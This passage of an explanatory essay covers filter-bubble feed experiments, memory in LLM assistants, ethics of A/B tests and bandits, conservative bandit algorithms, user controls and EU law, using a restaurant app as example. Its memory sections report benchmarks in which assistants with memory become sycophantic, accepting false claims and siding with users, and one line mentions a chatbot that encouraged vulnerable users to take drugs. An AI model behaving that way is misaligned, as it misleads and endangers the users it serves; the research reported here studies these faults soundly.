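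Participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, but Liu and colleagues argue that this was long enough to detect persuasion. In the comparable experiments they reviewed from the same journal, the median exposure was 101 seconds, and such brief exposures can change political attitudes. In their own study, the choice of starting video also changed moderates' opinions. They accept that the results can't rule out effects of months of viewing or effects on a small, vulnerable group.

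That reply is convincing about the immediate effect of slanted recommendations, but it doesn't settle the effect of a feedback loop, which builds up over time. The experimental site also based its recommendations on the last video, not on a profile that grew with each choice, so it tested the kind of recommendations found in a filter bubble but not the learning that creates one.

Longer experiments on real feeds have found some effects. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' political opinions in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching the other way had no comparable effect.

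The explanation for this asymmetry matters for new users. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off, so its early influence had become part of their own settings. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one and found no political effects, may have come too late to detect such influence. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* mentions a different criticism of these experiments, that other, undocumented changes to content may have confounded the results.

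X's algorithm promoted conservative content, and opinions moved in that direction, so the result is not evidence that personalisation drives each side to its own extreme. Neither switch significantly affected affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the other party's supporters relative to one's own.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different algorithms could reduce that hostility. The study had 9,386 participants. For up to six months around the 2024 US election, a browser extension changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of those in the treatment groups. It applied one of five new rules, such as promoting posts likely to appeal to both parties or adding reliable news. Together, the rules reduced affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party shrank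 by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. In recent decades, that gap has grown by an average of 0.6 points a year.

Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so less divisive content did not always reduce engagement. People did report slightly fewer positive experiences. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and Stray and colleagues expect that the effect would be larger if platforms adopted such rules themselves.

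Ranking can therefore influence political attitudes, but the average effects are small even after months. None of these experiments isolates the effect of personalisation, because the algorithms they compare also promote different kinds of content. For the restaurant app, it matters more that people's early follows, saves and selections can outlast the recommendations that prompted them.

### Personal information in the wrong place

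Many assistants built on language models now keep a memory. Software extracts notes from past conversations, searches them when the user asks something new, and adds the most relevant ones to the text the model reads. An onboarding interview can fill this memory efficiently, and the stored notes can then affect every later answer.

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, tested how often memory leads to over-personalisation, using 1,700 test cases based on 20 people's long-running conversations. They looked for three faults. Irrelevance means bringing up personal details that the question doesn't call for. Repetition means giving nearly the same answer to different questions. Sycophancy means agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy or objectivity, for example by accepting a false statement, confirming an event that isn't in the memory, or always taking the user's side in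 a dispute.

The team measured repetition by converting each answer into a vector and calculating

1 − average similarity between pairs of answers

Another language model graded the other two faults. Higher scores are better on every scale. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini with no memory, with a simple search of past conversations, and with MemU, a more elaborate system that summarises what it stores.

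| Fault | No memory | Simple search | MemU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, unrelated questions | 99.9 | 77.6 | 38.0 |
| Irrelevance, superficially related questions | 99.6 | 59.0 | 37.4 |
| Repetition | 71.9 | 63.3 | 54.0 |
| Sycophancy about facts | 81.0 | 38.6 | 37.8 |
| Sycophancy about values | 83.4 | 43.4 | 47.6 |
| Sycophancy about past events | 68.5 | 26.8 | 22.3 |

Across six models and four memory systems, adding memory lowered the overall score by 26.2% to 61.1%. Part of this drop was unavoidable, since a model without memory can't bring up irrelevant remembered details. That doesn't explain why scores for factual sycophancy also fell, with models rejecting false statements much less often when they had memory.

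Hu and colleagues traced over-personalisation to two stages. The memory systems retrieved notes even when none were relevant to the question. The models then gave the notes more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Filtering or compressing the notes helped only partly and often made useful personalisation worse. MemOS did best on a separate test of recalling facts but was among the worst for over-personalisation, so a company that measures only recall may choose a system with this problem.

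### Agreeing with remembered mistakes

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, examined sycophancy more closely. They generated conversations in which a user expresses a plausible misconception about science or medicine, or a principle that would justify an immoral act. Later, the model answered a question on the same subject. The team defined the sycophancy rate as

questions that switch to the user's wrong answer / questions the model got right without any context

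The important comparison is between a model that can read the whole earlier conversation and one that gets only a memory system's notes on it. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2 with three commercial memory systems.

| What the model could read | Sycophancy rate, science | Sycophancy rate, moral questions | Accuracy, moral questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% | 89.7% |
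| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% | 55.7% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% | 62.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% | 78.6% |

With Mem0, the model did only slightly better than chance on the moral questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% with the whole conversation to 40.2% with Mem0. The effect was much smaller on scientific questions, perhaps because the models had firmer knowledge to counter the user's claim.

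Bensal and colleagues conclude that the main cause is how memory systems compress conversations. They keep short statements of what the user believes and drop the surrounding discussion, including any correction by the assistant. Mem0's rate on moral questions was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the user's view in the original conversation and 42.1% when it had challenged it. The rate fell to 6.9% when the user admitted the mistake after being challenged.

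The conversations were synthetic, and human raters found the scientific ones less lifelike than real chats. The team used scenarios for which people broadly agreed on the right behaviour, to try to avoid the objection that moral views are a matter of preference and an assistant should respect them.

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory-induced sycophancy from the ordinary kind, in which a model responds to something the user says in the current conversation. When a model has a memory, an old remark can repeatedly influence its answers to neutral questions, even months later. When the researchers added a misleading memory to factual questions, the sycophancy rate of DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 24.3% to 52.3%.

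Removing false memories would not be enough, because accurate ones can also mislead an assistant. In *MemAdapter*, Ning, Meng and colleagues (2026) selected test cases in which every memory was accurate and relevant, yet accuracy fell from 96.0% without memory to 77.3% with it. Of the answers that were right without memory, 19.4% became wrong, always in the direction the memory suggested. The percentages suggest a small test, perhaps with as few as 75 questions, but the team's example makes the mechanism clear. An assistant that knows a user is a cardiologist should use that to decide how technically to explain a new guideline, not to favour the treatment the cardiologist prefers when the patient's records support another.

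If a visitor tells a restaurant app that they love noodles, that should affect which restaurants the app suggests for dinner, but not whether it reports that a noodle bar failed its hygiene inspection.

### Averages also fail people

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues that giving everyone the same answers to avoid these risks also has drawbacks. Companies usually train language models on many people's judgements combined into a single measure of quality. If 60% of those people prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful qualifications, the model learns to be direct, and the minority gets worse answers every time.

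The problem grows with the number of preferences. Suppose users split 60 to 40 on each of directness, length and formality, and the three preferences are independent. A model that follows the majority on all three fully matches only 0.6³, or about 22%, of its users. Averaging can be worse if preferences form separate clusters, because the average may fall between them and suit nobody. According to the paper, the people who provide these judgements are mostly English-speaking, Western and educated, so the users least represented in the training data often lose the most.

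Recommenders show the same pattern. A list of popular restaurants avoids building a profile but suits visitors with unusual tastes worst. In the Spotify experiment, the personalised group's combined listening was more varied.

The paper acknowledges that personalisation can create filter bubbles and lock people into their existing values. It proposes "bounded personalisation", in which a model adapts to individuals within safety limits that apply to everyone. It also says personalisation helps people with minority preferences without making the majority worse off. That is too optimistic, because models in the PrefDisco tests solved fewer problems when they adapted their answers to the user.

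The case for personalisation is strongest where the best answer depends on what the user wants, as with tone, level of detail or the choice of a restaurant. The evidence on sycophancy mostly concerns questions with a right answer, where a user's profile should change the explanation but not the conclusion. Medical advice and restaurant tips often involve both preferences and facts, so an assistant has to separate them within a single reply. The memory systems tested in 2026 did not do so reliably.

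## What protects a new user?

When the restaurant app asks about D to find out how the visitor feels about spice, it runs a small experiment on them. Companies run many experiments on users, mostly A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on randomly chosen groups. *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)* (Polonioli, Ghioni and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual steps. A team picks a goal and a measure of success, works out how many users it needs, runs the trial for a set period and reviews the results.

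A bandit follows no such plan, because it changes what it shows after every response and can continue for as long as the app exists. Nobody can approve what a particular visitor will see, because nobody can write it down in advance.

### Consent, cost and oversight

Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, raised early ethical questions about systems that experiment autonomously. They borrowed three principles from medical and behavioural research: protect people's autonomy, minimise the risk to them and distribute that risk fairly. They also asked whether the usual safeguards would still work on these systems. Microsoft's project page for the same work, *The Rise of Autonomous Experimentation* (2016), says that even scientists had hardly debated how these experiments affect people.

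Universities must normally have an ethics board review research on people, including how researchers obtain consent. Companies don't need such a review for A/B tests, and according to Polonioli and colleagues they rarely conduct one. Asking users' permission for each test would be impractical because companies run so many. Meyer (2018), in *Ethical Considerations When Companies Study*, reports that Google ran more than 10,000 experiments a year by 2016, and that a user of Microsoft's search engine Bing took part in about fifteen on any given day.

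Companies that ask for consent can also stop asking. Researchers at Imperial College London followed one of the world's largest online labour platforms for more than a decade. The platform at first let users opt in to experiments, but later enrolled them without telling them. Users seem to mind the secrecy. Straub's *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats* describes research in which nearly 40% of people valued transparency most in social media experiments, more than chose the purpose of the research or its effects.

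A restaurant app could reasonably tell newcomers once that it sometimes suggests a place partly to learn from their reaction, and let them turn these suggestions off.

Consent doesn't settle who should bear the risk of exploring. The visitor benefits from a question about spice because the answer improves their own list. But suppose the app sends them to a little-known restaurant on their last night to find out whether it is any good. The visitor risks a bad meal, and only later diners benefit from what the app learns. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, call this an externality that future users impose on the current one.

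Raghavan and colleagues also found that a majority can make the results worse for a minority. In one constructed example with T users, the minority's total regret grew at least in proportion to √T when the LinUCB bandit learned from everyone, but stayed constant when it learned from the minority alone. A slight variation of the example reversed the result. They proved that no algorithm can always come close to the better of the two outcomes.

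The cases are artificial, and the harm nearly disappears if the available options vary enough from user to user. A greedy algorithm then learns almost as well as any other without exploring on purpose. A town with many tourists and a wide choice of restaurants might have nearly enough variety, but a new user with rare tastes is the kind of person to whom the greedy app kept recommending restaurant A.

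Giving everyone the same amount of unfamiliar suggestions isn't fair, because some people tolerate them more easily than others. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) reports that the same pressure to explore is harder on some users than on others.

A board could oversee the app by reviewing its limits, since there is no fixed protocol to review. These limits would cover which questions the app may ask, what it counts as success, and how much worse than usual its suggestions may get. In *Recommending With, Not For*, Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) want users to help set such goals. They argue that users now mostly take part as test subjects, often without knowing it, and can respond only in ways the designers chose to measure.

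### The case for experimenting

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer (2015) thinks people object to experiments too readily. She says they distrust a company that compares A with B, but not one that imposes A on everyone because a manager likes it. Meyer calls this the "A/B illusion" and argues that running the comparison without consent is sometimes the more ethical choice.

This argument is strong for cold start, because an app that never explores still chooses for its users by showing them what the average diner likes, however rare their own tastes are. Developers who never test their app's questions also can't know whether answering them is worth anyone's time.

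But the argument for A/B testing assumes that the company could defend giving either version to everyone, and that it measures something users care about. A company doesn't meet the second condition if it tests "Would you like to make tonight special?" against a neutral question and keeps whichever brings in more bookings. Polonioli and colleagues suspect that many of today's dark patterns (interface designs that trick or pressure people) became established because they did well in A/B tests.

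### Keeping suggestions above a baseline

Conservative bandits limit how much exploration may cost. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. Let μ₀ be the average reward from the existing version and μ(s) the average reward from whatever the algorithm chooses in round s. The constraint is

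μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α) × t × μ₀ for every round t

where α is the share of reward the company is willing to risk, here 0.1. The difference between the two sides is a budget. Choosing the default adds αμ₀ to it, and exploring may reduce it.

The Conservative UCB algorithm first finds the option with the highest upper confidence bound. It chooses that option if cautious estimates show that the budget would stay at zero or above. Otherwise, it chooses the default, which builds up the budget. A simpler method saves up enough budget for the worst case before exploring at all, but this multiplies the guaranteed limit on regret, while Conservative UCB only adds a fixed amount to it.

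Suppose the most popular restaurant in town pleases 80% of visitors, so μ₀ = 0.8. With α = 0.1, the app has to average at least 0.72. Each dinner at the popular restaurant adds 0.08 to the budget. If the app has no data on another restaurant, it must allow for the possibility that nobody likes it. Trying it could then use up 0.72, so the app has to wait until the visitor's tenth dinner. If earlier diners' ratings show that the restaurant pleases at least half of visitors, trying it could use up only 0.22. The app can then try it at the fourth dinner, but a visitor who stays for only three dinners is still sent to the popular restaurant each time.

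If the app pools the budget across all its users, the guarantee no longer protects each of them. If 90 visitors go to the popular restaurant and 10 go somewhere they are certain to hate, the average is still 0.72, which meets the constraint. *Conservative Bandits* protects a company's total revenue, for which averages are fine. To protect individual users, the app needs either a separate budget for each one or the stricter version in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026), which applies the limit in every round instead of to the running total. Under that version, the app in the example could suggest only places that it expects to please at least 72% of visitors.

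*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the idea to options described by their features. It warns that data from the default may reveal little about options with different features, just as the visitor's dinners at restaurant A revealed nothing about spice.

For questions of the form "A or B?", Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, worked out a version that doesn't need ratings. They score each item x by its probability s(x) of beating the best item available, which is at most ½. If the user sees items x and y in a round and the trusted default is b, the constraint is

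sum of max{s(x), s(y)} ≥ (1 − α) × sum of s(b), after every round

Each pair is judged only by its better item, so a pair that includes the default is safe. When the budget runs low, the algorithm pairs the default with whichever promising item would make the comparison most informative. Pairing the default with itself would be equally safe, but the user's answer would be random.

Suppose the default restaurant's affinity is 1 point below the best restaurant's, which gives it a score of 0.27 under the model. A pair of restaurants that are both 3 points below the best scores only 0.05. With α = 0.1, the app needs eight pairs that include the default to offset one such pair.

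In tests on synthetic data, both of Deb and colleagues' algorithms satisfied the constraint in every round. Versions without the constraint violated it in the early rounds in nearly all settings, and a new user sees only those rounds.

With all of these methods, whoever runs the app still chooses what counts as a reward. If they choose the app's commission, the constraint keeps the commission above a baseline but doesn't help the visitor get a better dinner.

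### Skips, reasons, corrections and expiry dates

Other safeguards give users control over what the app learns. The simplest is to let them skip a question or answer "neither", so they don't have to invent a preference or disclose something they would rather keep private.

Skipping a question can reveal information about a user. If 30% of older visitors and 10% of younger ones skip a question about their age, and the two groups are equally common, a skip raises the probability that the visitor is older from 50% to 75%. To respect the user's refusal to answer, the app must leave its estimates unchanged after a skip.

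An app can state its purpose next to each question, such as "We ask about stairs so that we can leave out places you can't enter". This helps people decide whether to answer, and gives them and any auditor a claim to check. It offers less protection when a question has two uses. If an app asks a user to rate a particular restaurant to find out their age, it can still truthfully say that the rating improves recommendations.

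A profile that users can read and correct guards against false inferences. For example, a wheelchair user said no to restaurant A because of its stairs, but the app took the answer as evidence about price. This left its estimate of the user's taste for high prices at −0.48, with a variance of 0.2. Suppose the profile says "prefers cheap restaurants", and the user changes the setting to 0.5. If the app treats this correction as one more answer, with a noise variance of 0.1, its estimate rises only to 0.17, because the misread answer still counts. If the user can delete that answer first, the estimate rises to 0.42. Deletion is easy in the linear model because each answer adds its own term to the sums, and the app can subtract that term.

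To make such corrections possible, the app has to translate the taste vector into statements that people can judge, preferably without anchoring them.

Old answers should lose weight because tastes change. The basic model counts an answer from three years ago as much as one from yesterday. One remedy is to let the uncertainty grow with time. If the variance of the price estimate rises by 0.05 a month, it goes from 0.2 to 0.8 in a year, and a surprising new answer about A then moves the estimate about 1.7 times as far. Deleting old answers also leaves less for anybody to steal or misuse. Deletion suits answers about a budget or a diet better than a need for step-free access, which the user shouldn't have to keep repeating.

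### Do controls on large platforms work?

Large platforms let users change some of what the platforms have learned about them. *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions that people can clear their viewing history on YouTube and turn personalisation on or off on TikTok. Facebook and TikTok also explain why a post appeared, but only in broad categories. The paper considers most of these controls too blunt.

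Some newer controls apply to specific topics. In 2025, TikTok let users adjust how often they saw topics such as sport or current affairs. That December, Instagram began to show users in the United States the topics it had inferred for their video feed, and let them add or remove some. These tools resemble an onboarding interview, except that people can go back and change their answers.

Controls for rejecting recommendations can have little effect even when people use them. In 2022, the Mozilla Foundation tested YouTube's controls with data from more than 22,000 volunteers who had installed a browser extension. It compared people whose rejections were sent to YouTube with a control group whose rejections were not. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, and removing a video from the viewing history prevented 29%. The "dislike" and "not interested" buttons prevented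 only 12% and 11%. YouTube may have improved these controls since then.

Wu and colleagues designed a mock version of TikTok with finer controls. Users could decide how much weight to give five kinds of data, including their age and location, their searches and the topics they followed. They could also set the feed to rely more on recent or older behaviour. A "data diary" showed how their actions had changed what they saw. In interviews, 19 participants explained how the features helped them understand and influence recommendations. But the mock-up had no working recommender, so the study couldn't test whether the controls would improve people's feeds or whether people would keep using them.

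Many people probably wouldn't change their settings. Even MovieLens members, who are unusually keen on rating things, ignored nearly all the questions on their homepage. The default settings will therefore matter most.

### What the law covers

European Union law has the most detailed rules on these matters, although it doesn't specifically address onboarding questions. The table applies the main rules to an app that interviews new users.

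| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who must comply | Effect on onboarding questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | In force | Online platforms, except small companies | Bans manipulative wording and design, with exceptions |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | In force | Online platforms, except small companies | Requires an explanation of how answers affect recommendations |
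| Digital Services Act, Article 38 | In force | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Requires an option without profiling |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | In force | Providers and users of AI systems | Bans manipulation likely to cause significant harm |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | In force | All traders | Bans misleading or aggressive questions that affect purchases |
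| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | Proposal | All traders with an online interface | Would ban manipulative wording and design |

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids platforms from designing or running interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. A question worded to produce a yes could break this rule. But the article excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already covers. A leading question that sells an expensive dinner would therefore mostly fall under the directive. Article 25 also applies only to platforms. An app that publishes diners' reviews probably counts as one, but an app that lists only its own descriptions does not.

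Article 27 requires platforms to state in their terms the main criteria their recommender uses, why those criteria matter and how users can change them. If answers to opening questions are among those criteria, the platform must say so there. The article applies to how a system suggests or ranks information, so it doesn't clearly cover the rule for choosing the next question. An app that asks about specific restaurants is closer to being covered, because each question also shows the user a restaurant.

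Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. Building a taste vector from a user's answers counts as profiling, so new users can refuse it. The article doesn't limit what platforms may ask users who accept.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban could plausibly cover a chatbot that identified vulnerable users and encouraged them to take drugs, as a model did in the experiments on user feedback, but it would not cover an app that persuaded a visitor to choose a dinner costing twenty euros more.

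The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Article 10 would prohibit interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to distort their economic behaviour in other ways. Unlike Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, Article 10 would cover every business that sells to consumers online, so it wouldn't matter whether the restaurant app was a platform. A blacklist would name designs that are always unfair, and the Commission could add to it without a new law. In some cases the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

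The proposal is weaker on profiling. Article 12 would ban targeted advertising that uses sensitive data, such as religion or health, or that targets people the company is reasonably certain are minors. In its own impact assessment, the Commission had favoured a broader ban on advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but according to the blog, Article 12 doesn't contain one. Article 12 also wouldn't stop an app from choosing questions to find out an adult's age, because age isn't legally classed as sensitive data.

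The lawyers Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, 2026) see significant advances in the proposed EU Digital Fairness Act but have doubts about its scope and coherence. Domínguez de Olazábal (*The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, 2026) objects that the proposal leaves users with too much of the work of protecting themselves. The proposal includes an off switch for addictive features (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The evidence on controls supports the objection, because a switch protects only the people who find and use it.

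A related proposal, the KIDS Act, deals with children. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that this proposal and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their binding provisions. Neither is law yet, and the Digital Fairness Act would apply only twelve months after entering into force, so even immediate adoption wouldn't help new users before December 2027.

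### Enforcement, data protection and rules elsewhere

Two decisions show how authorities have used the existing articles of the Digital Services Act. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its blue checkmarks misled users about which accounts it had verified. Two months earlier, the Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta in an urgent case brought by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, because Facebook and Instagram returned users to a profiled feed after they had chosen one without profiling. The court ordered Meta to make the option easy to find and to save the user's choice.

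The Dutch case has a clear parallel in questions for new users, though neither case concerned them. An app that lets a visitor skip the interview but asks the same questions every time they open it also pressures them to reverse a choice they have already made.

Data protection law guards against hidden purposes better than any of these rules. The GDPR requires companies to tell people why they collect personal data, and restricts its use for other purposes. It also gives people the right to see and correct their data, and limits how long companies may keep it. An app that asks about restaurants to work out visitors' ages, but tells them only that it wants to improve their suggestions, would very probably break these rules. The breach would be harder to prove, because the evidence lies in how the app selects its questions.

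Outside Europe, consent obtained through dark patterns is invalid under California's privacy law, so a visitor who agreed to share data because of a misleading screen hasn't legally agreed. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require services to let people turn off personalised recommendations and select or delete the personal tags that the algorithm uses. A visitor could, for example, delete the tag "likes expensive restaurants". Neither law regulates how an app chooses its questions.

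None of these rules limits exploration either. If the app sends the visitor to a bad restaurant on their last night to collect data about the place, it has probably broken no law, as long as it didn't mislead them about the reason for the recommendation.
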